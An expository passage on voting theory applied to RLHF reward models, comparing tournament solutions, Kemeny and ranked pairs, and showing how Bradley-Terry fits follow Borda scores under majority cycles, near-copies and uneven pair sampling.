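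Brandt and Lederer defend the top cycle on different grounds, its resistance to strategic voting. They consider rules that depend only on majority margins, can select any set of responses for some group of voters, and give the same result when every voter is duplicated. Among these, the top cycle is the only rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

The theorem relies on a strict definition of a gain, under which a voter must prefer every added response to everything in the old set, and everything in the new set to every removed response. Suppose two annotators rank X, Y, Z; two rank Z, X, Y; and one ranks Y, Z, X. The majorities form a cycle, so the top cycle is {X, Y, Z}. If the last annotator reports Z, Y, X instead, Z becomes the Condorcet winner and the top cycle shrinks to {Z}. This removes the annotator's least favourite response, X, but also their favourite,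 Y, so it doesn't count as a gain.

Under plurality rule, which selects the responses with the most first-place rankings, the same false report does count as a gain, because it changes the outcome from a tie between X and Z to Z alone, and the annotator prefers Z to X.

How much this protection against misreporting matters depends on who supplies the labels. Contractors paid by the hour may have little reason to misreport their preferences, but users who want to influence a chatbot's behaviour might. The drawback is that, as Brandt and Lederer's theorem implies, a rule with this protection must ignore the size of each majority. In the five-response example, the top cycle excludes D, the most popular first choice, because of three very narrow losses.

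## Narrower ways to choose within the top cycle

The top cycle of a, b, c and d includes c, even though all three annotators prefer b to c. Six narrower rules exclude c. Like the top cycle, they depend only on which response wins each pair. In this example, a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a.

### Six ideas of what a winner is

A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority, and the Copeland set contains the responses with the highest score. Here a and b score 2 while c and d score 1, so the set is {a, b}.

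The uncovered set contains the responses that no other response covers, where x covers y if x beats y and every response that y beats. Here b covers c, because c beats only d, and b beats both c and d. Nothing covers the other three, so the set is {a, b, d}. Equivalently, a response is in the uncovered set if, for every other response, it either beats that response or beats one that does. Response d qualifies because it beats a, and a beats b and c. Response c does not, because it needs three wins to reach b, going through d and a.

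The Banks set contains the top response of every cycle-free group that can't be enlarged without creating a cycle. The groups {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {a, d} qualify, and their top responses are a, b and d. Response c tops the group {c, d}, but b can be added above it without creating a cycle, so c isn't in the set. Jeffrey Banks arrived at this set in 1985 by asking which proposals can win when a committee votes strategically on amendments one at a time.

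The minimal covering set is the smallest set such that, whenever we add one outsider, some member covers it within the enlarged set. The minimal covering set is again {a, b, d}, since b covers c.

The bipartisan set comes from a game. Two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose response loses the majority vote pays the other a dollar. A player who names a, b and d with probability one third each will, on average, break even against any of those three and win 33 cents against c. An optimal player therefore never names c. Every tournament has exactly one optimal set of probabilities, which is a maximal lottery when every win counts the same. The bipartisan set contains the responses with positive probability, here {a, b, d}.

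The tournament equilibrium set, which Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1990, gives less weight to defeats by weak opponents. A response's serious challengers are the winners when the same rule is applied to only the responses that beat it. Both a and b beat c, but a beats b, so c's only serious challenger is a. Likewise, a's only serious challenger is d, b's is a, and d's is b. A set is retentive if it contains the serious challengers of all its members, and the rule selects every response in a minimal retentive set. A retentive set that contains a must contain d, and therefore b, so the result is {a, b, d}.

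These rules can disagree once there are more responses. In their chapter on tournament solutions, Brandt and colleagues give an example that amounts to adding a response e, which beats b but loses to a, c and d. Then b no longer covers c, because c beats e and b doesn't. The uncovered set and the Banks set both grow to {a, b, c, d}, the Copeland set shrinks to {a}, and the other three sets stay at {a, b, d}. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023) shows that two of the rules can have no winner in common.

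### Unanimity, near-copies and extra support

None of the six rules can select a response if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. Suppose everyone prefers b to c. Anyone who prefers c to some third response also prefers b to that response, so b beats everything that c beats and therefore covers c. All six rules select only uncovered responses. Brandt and colleagues report that any tournament solution that sometimes selects a covered response can also select one that everyone ranks below the same alternative.

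The protection also extends to near-unanimous preferences. If 99 percent of annotators prefer b to c, b's share against any third response is at most one percentage point below c's. So b covers c unless c beats some response with the support of 51 percent of annotators or fewer.

Near-copies matter because language models often write several versions of the same answer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) lists immunity to near-duplicates among the properties developers must trade off when choosing a voting rule. In the four-response example, c behaves like a copy of b, since both lose to a and beat d. Without c, the other three responses form a cycle with one win each, so the Copeland set contains all three. Adding c gives a and b a second win each, so d drops out even though its results against a and b haven't changed. If the pool contained ten versions of b, a would have ten wins and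 d would still have one.

The other five rules don't have this problem. They choose the best groups of near-copies, and then the best responses within each of those groups. But this is guaranteed only if each response outside a group beats every near-copy in it or loses to all of them. That condition can fail in a close contest, where an outside response might beat one near-copy with 51 percent and lose to another with 49.

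Discarding losers can also change the result. If a developer removes c and d and applies the Copeland rule again, only a wins, because a beats b. A rule is stable if adding or removing losing responses never changes the winners. The top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are stable. Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* that no stable rule is narrower than the bipartisan set. If the number of responses is odd and a coin flip decides each pair, the bipartisan set contains half the responses on average. In large tournaments decided by coin flips, the uncovered, Banks and minimal covering sets almost always contain every response.

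Extra support should never hurt a response, so a winner should remain a winner if one of its defeats becomes a win and nothing else changes. Only the tournament equilibrium set violates this condition. It would satisfy the condition if and only if every tournament had just one minimal retentive set, as Schwartz conjectured. The first disproof, in 2013, implied a counterexample with about 10^136 alternatives, and researchers then found one with 24. The conjecture holds for all tournaments with up to 14 alternatives, so the flaw hardly matters for small pools of responses.

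| Rule | Can a unanimously worse response win? | Can near-copies change which other responses win? | Can extra support hurt? | Time to decide whether a given response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | Yes | No | No | Grows as n² |
| Copeland set | No | Yes | No | Grows as n² |
| Uncovered set | No | No | No | Grows as about n^2.38 |
| Minimal covering set | No | No | No | Polynomial |
| Bipartisan set | No | No | No | Polynomial |
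| Banks set | No | No | No | NP-complete |
| Tournament equilibrium set | No | No | Yes | PSPACE-complete |

### What the rules cost to compute

If an algorithm's running time grows as n², where n is the number of responses, it is proportional to the number of pairs. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time in the worst case. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

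The last entry in the table, dated November 2026, comes from *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*. Dickey and Terzoglou (2026) used AI for most of the research. Their proof turns a logical formula with "for all" or "there exists" before each variable into a tournament where one particular alternative wins exactly when the formula is true. For each variable, the tournament has two alternatives that lose to different sets of opponents. Applying the rule to these two evaluates the rest of the formula once with the variable true and once with it false. A formula with 10 variables and 20 clauses becomes a tournament with 218 alternatives.

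Finding one member of the tournament equilibrium set can be much easier than checking whether a particular response belongs to it. Dickey and Terzoglou show that if some response loses to at most four others, a computer can find a member in time that grows as n², where n is the number of responses. Every tournament with up to ten responses meets this condition.

A Banks winner is easy to find in any tournament. We go through the responses in any order and keep each one that beats all those kept so far. The last one kept is a Banks winner. The developer in the earlier example compared each new response only with the current favourite, and so replaced b with a, a with d and d with c. Under the stricter procedure, the developer would reject d because it doesn't beat b, reject c too, and end up with a.

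For a small pool, collecting labels is likely to cost more than any of these computations. Suksompong (2021), in *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice*, reports a proof by Palash Dey that finding the whole Copeland, uncovered or Banks set for n responses can require a number of comparisons proportional to n². Proving that a single response belongs to one of these sets can take far fewer, depending on the set. With 100 responses, 99 comparisons are enough to prove that a response in the uncovered set belongs there, according to *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, but proving that a response is a Copeland winner can take 4,851 of the 4,950 possible comparisons.

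### Rankings that overrule some majorities

A reward model has to score the losing responses too, so a set of winners isn't enough. Copeland scores give an order, often with ties, and Bradley-Terry training gives the same order when each pair has exactly one label. Other rules return a full ranking and differ in which majorities they overrule to get it.

*Weighted tournament solutions*, Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier's chapter in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016), describes several such rules. John Kemeny's 1959 rule chooses the ranking that agrees with the most individual preferences, counted across all annotators and pairs. This ranking also minimizes the total margin of the majorities it overrules.

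In the earlier population, 65 percent prefer A to B, 75 percent prefer B to C and 60 percent prefer C to A, so the margins are 30, 50 and 20 points. Kemeny's rule overrules the majority with the smallest margin, which prefers C to A, and ranks the responses A, B, C. Ranking them by their HodgeRank scores gives B, A, C, which also overrules the majority that prefers A to B.

Nicolaus Tideman's ranked pairs method, from 1987, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts B over C, then A over B, and rejects C over A. The resulting ranking is again A, B, C.

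The two methods can choose different winners when there are more responses. In an example from the *Handbook*, 16 voters prefer d to a by 11 to 5, and prefer a to both c and e by the same margin. They also prefer both c and e to d by 10 to 6. Ranked pairs accepts the three larger majorities and puts d first, which means overruling two majorities with margins of 4 votes each. Kemeny's rule puts a first, because that overrules only one majority, with a margin of 6. (The example has a fifth alternative, which doesn't affect this choice.)

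Kemeny's rule has a statistical justification if labels are noisy observations of a shared quality. Under a simple model of that noise, it picks the ranking that makes the annotators' rankings most probable. Even under that model, the response it ranks first isn't always the one most likely to be best, and the Borda count may be a better way to find that response.

Adding near-copies of A can change Kemeny's choice from A to C. Suppose the pool contains three versions of A, with the same preference shares as before. Placing all three above C overrules three 20-point margins, or 60 points in total. Placing C above B overrules only one margin of 50, so Kemeny ranks C first. Tideman designed ranked pairs to avoid this problem, and that method still puts the versions of A first.

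Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with four annotators, but it is feasible for a small pool of responses. Although twenty responses have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings, a method that builds the best ranking from those of smaller groups has to consider only about a million groups. Ranked pairs is fast once the developer has fixed a way to break ties, but deciding whether a given response could win under some way of breaking ties is NP-complete.

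### Why a symmetric cycle has no best ranking

In Condorcet's profile, renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves every preference share unchanged. The shares therefore support the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally. A rule that returns only one of them must use something other than the annotators' preferences.

Kemeny's rule returns all three rankings. Ranked pairs accepts the first two majorities it processes and overrules the third, so the winner depends on how the developer breaks ties. The developer might use the order of the data file, or one annotator's ranking, in which case that annotator decides the winner.

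Exact symmetry is rare in real data, but a small imbalance is hardly a better reason to pick a winner. If one annotator in the five-response example switched from C to A, the majority for C over A would fall from 200 to 199, and that single label would make both methods put A first.

Requiring a reward to respect majorities doesn't determine how to order the responses in a cycle either. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proves that its rewards follow the majority ranking when one exists. A cycle has no such ranking, so any order of A, B and C meets the requirement.

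### When 51 percent counts the same as 95 percent

In the five-response example, all six narrower sets contain A, B and C. Each set lies inside the top cycle, and A, B and C are interchangeable in the pattern of arrows, so a tournament solution must select all three or none. D loses to each of them with 49 percent of the vote and E loses to D with 5 percent, but these rules count these losses the same.

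Ignoring the margins can make the result depend on a few people. If the four annotators reversed A's win over D, D would enter the top cycle. A would also drop out of the Copeland set, because it would have two wins instead of three. The uncovered set would still contain A, B and C, because C would cover D.

Some rules that use margins give D a better result. The maximin rule judges each response by its worst comparison. A, B and C each get a third of the vote in their worst comparison, while D gets 49 percent, so D wins. Without E in the pool, D would lose to every other response, but the rule would still choose it. The *Handbook* treats this as a serious drawback.

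Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs also use margins, but only to decide which majorities to overrule when there is a cycle. D's narrow defeats aren't part of any cycle, so both methods rank D below A, B and C.

A weighted version of the uncovered set is a middle option. In this version, x covers y if x beats y and gets at least as many votes as y against every other response. A doesn't cover D, because A gets 100 votes against C and D gets 147. B and C don't cover D either, for similar reasons. D does cover E, so the weighted uncovered set is {A, B, C, D}.

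## What a Bradley-Terry fit does with cyclic labels

Training a Bradley-Terry reward model adjusts the rewards until the recorded labels are as probable as possible. This is also a voting rule, but unlike the rules in the previous section, which start from the majorities, it neither counts majorities nor checks for cycles.

The rule is easiest to see if each response to a prompt has its own reward, which can take any value. Real reward models score all responses with one set of parameters, which causes additional failures.

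### Matching the total number of wins

Suppose n(y, z) labels compare response y with response z, and a share P(y, z) of them favour y. The total logistic loss adds up, over all pairs,

−n(y, z) × [P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + P(z, y) log σ(r(z) − r(y))].

The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t). Using this, the derivative of the total loss with respect to r(y) is

Σ n(y, z) × [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)],

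where the sum runs over every other response z. At the minimum this is zero for every y, which gives

Σ n(y, z) P(y, z) = Σ n(y, z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the number of labels that y won, and the right side is the number the model predicts it would win. The loss is convex, so any rewards that make the two sides equal for every response minimise it.

The fit therefore matches each response's total, but it can get every pair wrong. In Condorcet's profile, each response wins 2/3 of the labels against one opponent and 1/3 against the other, for a total of 1. Equal rewards predict 1/2 against each, which also totals 1. So the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts an even split on all three pairs, though each actually splits two to one.

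More generally, if annotators compare all pairs equally often, a cycle does not affect the fitted rewards. Raising the shares for A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount makes each response gain against one opponent and lose equally against another, so its total and its reward stay the same. In the five-response example, reversing the cycle among A, B and C or replacing it with three even splits would not change the fitted rewards.

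HodgeRank and a Bradley-Terry fit both discard the circulating part of the preferences, but HodgeRank measures it in log-odds and Bradley-Terry in shares. The results are often close. In the earlier population, where 65 percent prefer A to B, 75 percent prefer B to C and 60 percent prefer C to A, HodgeRank gave B, A and C scores of 0.39, 0.30 and 0. The Bradley-Terry rewards are about 0.34, 0.27 and 0, so B again ranks above A even though 65 percent prefer A.

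### The Borda theorem

Suppose annotators have compared every pair equally often. The numbers n(y, z) then cancel, leaving S(y) on the left, the sum of y's preference shares against all the other responses. Dividing S(y) by the number of other responses gives y's Borda score. If annotators rank all the responses, S(y) is also the average number of responses they place below y. This is the usual form of the Borda count in voting, where last place gets no points, second to last gets one, and so on.

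The theorem is that r(y) > r(y′) exactly when S(y) > S(y′). Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. The condition above almost has the same right side for every response, except that each response skips the comparison with itself. We can put that comparison back as a tie by adding 1/2 to both sides:

S(y) + 1/2 = f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y.

The function f is the same for every response. Each of its terms increases with t, so f does too, and a response with a larger S(y) must have a larger reward.

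According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo found this condition in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments, Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, and Lester Ford did so again in 1957. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the results, in which case the Borda order is the order of the true strengths. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the theorem in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later restated it for RLHF. The proof does not assume that the model generated the results, so the theorem holds for any shares, cyclic or not, as long as finite rewards minimise the loss.

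### The five-response example

This is the fit when all ten pairs are compared equally often. Only differences between rewards matter, so the rewards of A, B and C are set to zero.

| Response | Summed share S(y) | Fitted reward | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.42 | 0.30 | 1 |
| A, B and C (each) | 2.06 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1.40 | −0.55 | 0 |

The fit gives D the highest reward, even though D loses to every member of the top cycle. So the fit fails the winner standard if only members of the top cycle count as acceptable winners.

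| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 67% | 50% |
| D over A, B or C | 49% | 57% |
| A, B or C over E | 55% | 63% |
| D over E | 95% | 70% |

The model overestimates D's win rate by about 8 percentage points against each of A, B and C, and underestimates it by 25 points against E. The errors cancel in D's total wins, which is all the fit has to match.

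D's lead of 0.30 is enough to make it the trained model's most likely response by far. If the starting language model is equally likely to give any of the five responses and the penalty strength β is 0.1, training raises D's probability from 20 percent to about 87 percent. With no penalty, D's probability becomes 100 percent. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that unpenalised RLHF always picks the response with the highest Borda score. They object that a group slightly larger than half can then decide the whole output. The outcome here is odder, because D takes over even though 51 percent of annotators prefer each of A, B and C to it.

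D ranks first only because the pool includes E, a response that almost nobody likes as much as D. Without E, D's summed share would be 1.47 and the other three would have 1.51 each, so D's reward would be −0.04, the lowest of the four.

### Is the Borda order a mistake?

Kenneth Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids this kind of change, because it requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that the condition is too strict, because it prevents a voting rule from accounting for how strongly people prefer one option to another. Only the Borda count satisfies a weaker version of the condition together with several requirements that nearly all voting rules meet.

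Someone who ranks D first, E second and A third may well prefer D to A by more than someone who ranks D immediately above A. In the five-response example, 135 of the people who prefer D to A put E between them, compared with 15 of those who prefer A to D. If putting E between them indicates a stronger preference, D's supporters feel more strongly than A's, and perhaps D ought to win.

But E is a clumsier version of D. Anyone who wants a short answer will naturally rank both short answers at the top, even if they only mildly prefer short answers to detailed ones. So E's position mostly reflects its similarity to D. A third option measures intensity well only if the options are sensibly spread out, and nobody arranges a pool of sampled responses that way.

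Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a broadly acceptable compromise that no group strongly opposes. Critics of the Borda rule complain that it favours bland responses for the same reason. The description is often accurate. Suppose 51 percent of people rank X, Y, Z and 49 percent rank Y, Z, X. A majority likes X best, but nobody ranks Y below second. Y's pairwise vote shares sum to 1.49 and X's to 1.02, so Y gets the higher reward.

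D isn't a compromise of this kind, because 147 annotators rank it first and the other 153 rank it fourth or fifth. A high Borda score shows that a response did well on average against the other responses in the pool. Whether a high score indicates a compromise depends on which other responses were included.

### Which pairs the annotators compare

The Borda theorem applies when all pairs have equal numbers of labels, but a similar result holds if the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same source. The rewards then follow a Borda order in which each opponent counts in proportion to how often the source produces it.

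Suppose A, B, C and D appear equally often and E appears less often. D gets the highest reward as long as E appears more than one tenth as often as each of the others. Below that threshold, A, B and C get higher rewards than D.

Since the pairs usually come from the language model itself, training it on one reward can overturn that reward's ranking in the next fit. After the training run with β at 0.1, the model gives D about 87 percent of the time and almost never gives E. If the developer draws new pairs from this model and fits a new reward to their labels alone, A, B and C rank above D. This happens even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed, because they now almost never see E.

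When the pairs follow no such pattern, the order of the rewards can differ from the order of the average shares, because responses face different opponents. Suppose 90 percent of people prefer P to Q, X gets 40 percent against P, and Y gets 60 percent against Q. If these are the only comparisons, the fit matches all three shares exactly, with rewards of 2.20 for P, 1.79 for X, 0.41 for Y and 0 for Q. X has a lower average share than Y but a much higher reward. This correction is sensible when the Bradley-Terry model is true, because X faced the stronger opponent.

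With a cycle there is no true strength to correct for, and the choice of pairs picks the winner. Pásztor and colleagues make the point with Condorcet's three types of annotator. Suppose the types are equally common but nobody compares A with C. The remaining labels put A above B and B above C, each by two to one, so the fit gives A the highest reward. In full:

| Missing pair | Highest reward | Middle | Lowest |
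|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C equal | | |
| A and C | A (0.69) | B (0) | C (−0.69) |
| A and B | B (0.69) | C (0) | A (−0.69) |
| B and C | C (0.69) | A (0) | B (−0.69) |

In each case, the response that the model ranks first would have lost the missing comparison. When the missing pair is A and C, the model fits the collected labels perfectly but predicts that 80 percent of people prefer A to C, when in fact 33 percent do. The training loss doesn't reflect this error because nobody collected labels comparing A and C.

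The same thing can happen when annotators compare every pair. If they compare A with C half as often as each of the other two pairs, A still comes first, with a reward of 0.17, and C comes last, with −0.17.

### Near-copies

Adding near-copies of a response also changes which comparisons count. Procaccia and colleagues give the example of a response with one adjective swapped for a synonym.

Adding a second version of A to Condorcet's profile, one that people like exactly as much as the first, breaks the three-way tie. C now wins because its win over A counts twice. C's summed share is 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3, or 1.67, while each version of A has 1.5 and B has 1.33. The fitted rewards are 0.17 for C, 0 for both versions of A and −0.17 for B. With ten versions of A, C's reward rises to 0.52 and B's falls to −0.52.

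So in a cycle, writing more versions of a response helps the response that beats it. This can happen by accident, but Procaccia and colleagues also mention deliberate manipulation. Someone who wanted C to win could add many copies of A to the pool while still voting honestly.

A method is robust to approximate clones if, whenever an added response is close enough to an existing one, the two get nearly the same reward and the rewards of all the existing responses barely change. The standard Bradley-Terry fit meets the first condition here, since both versions of A score the same, but fails the second.

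Their remedy is to give crowded responses less weight:

1. Represent each response as a point in space, so that similar responses lie close together.
2. Pick a random point in the space of possible responses and find the nearest response in the pool. A response's weight is the chance that it is the nearest.
3. Multiply the loss for each pair by the weights of both responses.

If A, B and C each start with a third of the space, the two versions of A split their third and have a weight of 1/6 each. If a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, every response then has a weighted average share of 1/2, and all the rewards are equal again.

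Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss, with a small penalty on large rewards, is robust in this sense if preference shares change gradually with distance. They also ran a limited test, using answers to a single prompt and language models as annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones.

The proof does depend on how text is mapped to points. Halpern and colleagues note that a developer no longer has to find the duplicates but must decide what counts as close. A bad map could place two answers that differ only by the word "not" close together, even though every reader would see them as opposites.

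The weighted loss doesn't fix the five-response example either. Even if D and E were close enough on the map to share one response's weight equally, D would still have the highest reward. Annotators prefer D to E 95 percent of the time, and down-weighting crowded regions removes only part of the effect of a similar but clearly worse response.

### Taking the majority vote first

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* proposes a different change to the training data, replacing several annotators' labels for a pair with a single label that records the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many well-known systems already do this and treat the minority's labels as noise.

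With one such label per pair, every share is either 0 or 1. The summed share S(y) is then the number of responses that y beats by majority, its Copeland score. The Borda theorem still applies, so the rewards are in the same order as the Copeland scores.

This is an improvement if we want the reward to respect majorities. A Condorcet winner gets the highest reward, because it beats every other response and each of the others loses at least once. If there are no cycles, the rewards reproduce the whole majority ranking. In the example of X, Y and Z, X now comes first, as 51 percent of people wanted. In the five-response example, A, B and C form the top cycle and share the highest reward, because they have three wins each and D has only one.

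The paper also offers this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice. Each comparison usually has only one label, so the labels are already 0 or 1 and ordinary training follows the Copeland order. The paper calls this largely incidental, a by-product of cost.

That explanation has two problems. The smaller one is that the proof sets the derivative of the loss to zero without checking that any finite rewards satisfy this condition, and no finite rewards do in the case the theorem covers.

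### When no finite rewards fit

A Condorcet winner among n responses has n − 1 wins. To match that total, the model would have to predict that it beats every opponent 100 percent of the time, but the logistic function never reaches 100 percent. Widening the gap between the winner's score and the others always lowers the loss further, so no finite scores give a best fit.

Suppose we draw an arrow from response y to response z whenever at least one label prefers y to z. In general, finite rewards minimise the loss exactly when the resulting graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of arrows leads from every response to every other.

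If the graph isn't strongly connected, some group of responses has never lost a label to an outsider. Raising the rewards of the whole group by the same amount changes no prediction inside the group or among the outsiders. It can only make the labels between the two more probable, so there is always something to gain, or at least nothing to lose, by raising them further. (If no labels at all link the group to the outsiders, the gap between them is simply undetermined.)

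If the graph is strongly connected, the loss has its minimum at finite rewards. Suppose n responses are sorted by reward, and the highest is R above the lowest. Then at least two neighbours are separated by a gap of R/(n − 1) or more. Because the graph is strongly connected, at least one label prefers a response below that gap to one above it, and that label alone adds at least R/(n − 1) to the loss. The loss therefore grows without limit as R increases.

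The full set of labels in the five-response example meets the condition for finite rewards, because every pair has labels in both directions. The majority labels don't meet it, because none of them ranks D or E above a member of the top cycle. The rewards of A, B and C stay equal to each other, but their gap above D grows without bound, and so does D's gap above E. In any tournament of majority labels, finite rewards exist only if the top cycle contains every response.

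A developer can stop this with a penalty on large rewards. Adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss changes the condition for equal comparisons to

S(y) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) + λ r(y).

Procaccia and colleagues prove a result of this form in terms of average win rates. The right side, with the usual 1/2 added, still rises with r(y), so the rewards are still ordered by S(y), and they are now always finite. The penalty therefore makes the Copeland result hold too.

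It doesn't give the size of the gaps any meaning, however. With majority labels in the five-response example, the gap between A and D depends almost entirely on λ:

| Penalty strength λ | Gap between A and D | Predicted share preferring A to D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 98% |
| 0 | Infinite | 100% |

The actual share is 51 percent. Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty, and the gap then depends on when the developer stopped. Either way, training pushes the language model strongly away from a response that nearly half the annotators prefer.

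### One label is one person's choice

The larger problem is that a single label records one person's choice, not the population's majority preference. The theorem guarantees the highest reward to the response that beats all others in the labels, but that response may not be the population's Condorcet winner.

In InstructGPT, the labels for a prompt typically came from one contractor's ranking, so their Condorcet winner is that contractor's favourite response. Fitting a separate, unconstrained reward for each response to those labels would correctly recover the contractor's ranking, but that ranking has little to do with majorities.

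If a different randomly chosen person labels each pair, the fitted rewards depend on who is chosen. In the earlier example, 51 percent of the population rank A > B > C and the rest split evenly between B > C > A and C > A > B, so A is the Condorcet winner. With one label per pair, A gets the highest reward only 39 percent of the time. In 31 percent of cases the labels form a cycle and all the rewards are equal, and in the other 30 percent B or C comes first.

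The chance that y wins its one label against z is P(y, z), so over many such draws the average number of labels y wins approaches the sum of its shares, S(y), which is its Borda score. In the five-response example D wins 2.42 labels on average and A, B and C win 2.06 each. D has the most wins outright in about 19 percent of draws, compared with 12 percent for each of A, B and C, and most of the remaining draws are ties. Single labels produce the Copeland order of a random tournament that favours responses with high Borda scores.

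So the one-label argument doesn't explain how RLHF could follow the population's majorities. A better explanation may be that on many prompts people mostly agree, and the Borda and Copeland rules pick the same response.

Majority voting with several labels per pair is better justified, but it has a drawback that the theorem does not show. Suppose a developer collects 101 labels on each pair from the population with 51 percent for the ranking A, B, C. As in the earlier samples of 101 people, C beats A about 42 percent of the time, and the majority labels then almost always form a cycle that makes the rewards equal. Although majority voting is designed to find the Condorcet winner, which is A, the ordinary Borda-style fit to the raw labels finds it far more reliably here. That fit puts A first about 99 percent of the time because it also counts the size of A's win over B.

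The five-response example is the reverse case. More labels only make it more certain that the ordinary fit will rank D first, whereas majority voting would choose from the top cycle if the labels showed the true majorities. But with 101 labels per pair, all three 51 percent majorities over D appear in the labels only about 20 percent of the time. A developer would need close to 7,000 labels per pair to get each of them right 95 percent of the time.

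Most developers don't have enough comparisons to estimate a separate reward for each response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical dataset has N/2 comparisons for N responses, with each response compared once. Estimating N separate rewards takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, scores whole chatbots and has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models.

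When each response is compared only once, fitting a separate reward to each response is useless. The gap between the winner's reward and the loser's grows without limit in every pair, and no comparison links one pair to another. A penalty on large rewards keeps them finite, but then all the winners get the same reward and all the losers get the same lower one. Sun and colleagues conclude that estimating a separate reward for each response is impractical, and that a usable reward model has to predict rewards from features that responses share.

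## Reward models that share features across responses

A reward model that can score new text computes each reward from features. It turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and a final step, the score head, turns those numbers into a reward. Because every response goes through the same score head, a label that raises one response's reward also changes the rewards of responses with similar features, including responses to other prompts.

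### What merging responses costs

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* studies rewards of the form r(y) = g(φ(y)), where φ is the representation and the score head g can be any function. If φ gives two responses the same features, their rewards must be equal.

The paper judges a reward by its excess loss, which is the average logistic loss per comparison minus the loss from predicting every preference share exactly. For a pair with share p and prediction q, the excess is

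KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Let the merged share P̃(y, y′) be the average preference share over all pairs with the same representations as y and y′. Then

excess loss = average KL(P, P̃) + average KL(P̃, σ(r(y) − r(y′))).

The first term, the embedding loss, is the information lost in merging. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly the reward fits the merged shares. The split is exact because the model makes the same prediction for every pair that the representation merges, so how well that prediction can fit those pairs depends only on their average share.

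The paper's example uses Condorcet's shares and two binary features. Response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). With only the first feature, A and C have the same value, so they merge. Their merged share over B is the average of A's 2/3 and C's 1/3, which is 1/2. Equal rewards fit this perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero, but the embedding loss is 0.057 for each comparison between different responses. With both features, no responses merge and the embedding loss is zero. The best rewards are still equal because of the cycle, so the agreement cost rises to 0.057 and the total loss stays the same.

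The table shows further effects of merging in the five-response example. It gives the average loss per comparison between different responses, using the best reward for each representation.

| Responses merged | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.046 | 0.046 | D |
| A, B and C | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.046 | D |
| D and E | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.067 | A, B and C |
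| All five | 0.068 | 0 | 0.068 | All equal |

Majority cycles account for only part of the agreement cost, which covers every failure of the share standard. When nothing merges, the comparison between D and E contributes 44 percent of the agreement cost, though that pair is not part of any majority cycle.

A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a better winner. If the representation ignored clumsiness, D and E would have the same features, so D's wins over E could no longer raise its reward. The total loss would rise by almost half, but the members of the top cycle would get the highest reward.

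### A lower bound from cycle sums

The paper proves that the agreement cost is at least

(1/18) × the average of κ × (cycle sum)²,

where the average runs over three responses drawn independently. The cycle sum uses the merged shares, and κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs.

The proof first shows that the loss in agreement on each pair is at least p(1 − p)/2 times the squared error in the predicted log-odds. Reward differences around a cycle of three responses add up to zero, so the three errors must add up to the cycle sum, and their squares add up to at least a third of the cycle sum squared. Averaging over all triples gives the bound.

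For Condorcet's profile the bound is 0.012, while the true excess loss is 0.038. Most of the gap arises because three draws from only three responses are rarely all different. The excess loss is below 0.057 here because independent draws pair a response with itself a third of the time.

The theorem applies only if the reward never predicts a more lopsided split than the merged share. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can violate this condition, which the paper calls mild. In the five-response example, the fit predicts that 57 percent prefer D to A, when 49 percent actually do. The bound still happens to hold, at 0.007 compared with a true value of 0.037.

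### Do richer features make the fit worse?

Making a representation finer can't increase its average squared error in the shares, but it also can't reduce the paper's lower bound on the frequency of cycles. The paper therefore concludes that the largest representation may be suboptimal and that the best size depends on the dataset.

Its experiments fit one score to each group of merged responses. The synthetic data come from several types of annotator, whose utilities combine a shared ranking, a cyclic component that differs between types, and noise. Random binary codes represent the items, and each added dimension reveals one more digit. The real datasets are Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbots' answers). Two small pretrained sentence encoders supply the features for the real datasets.

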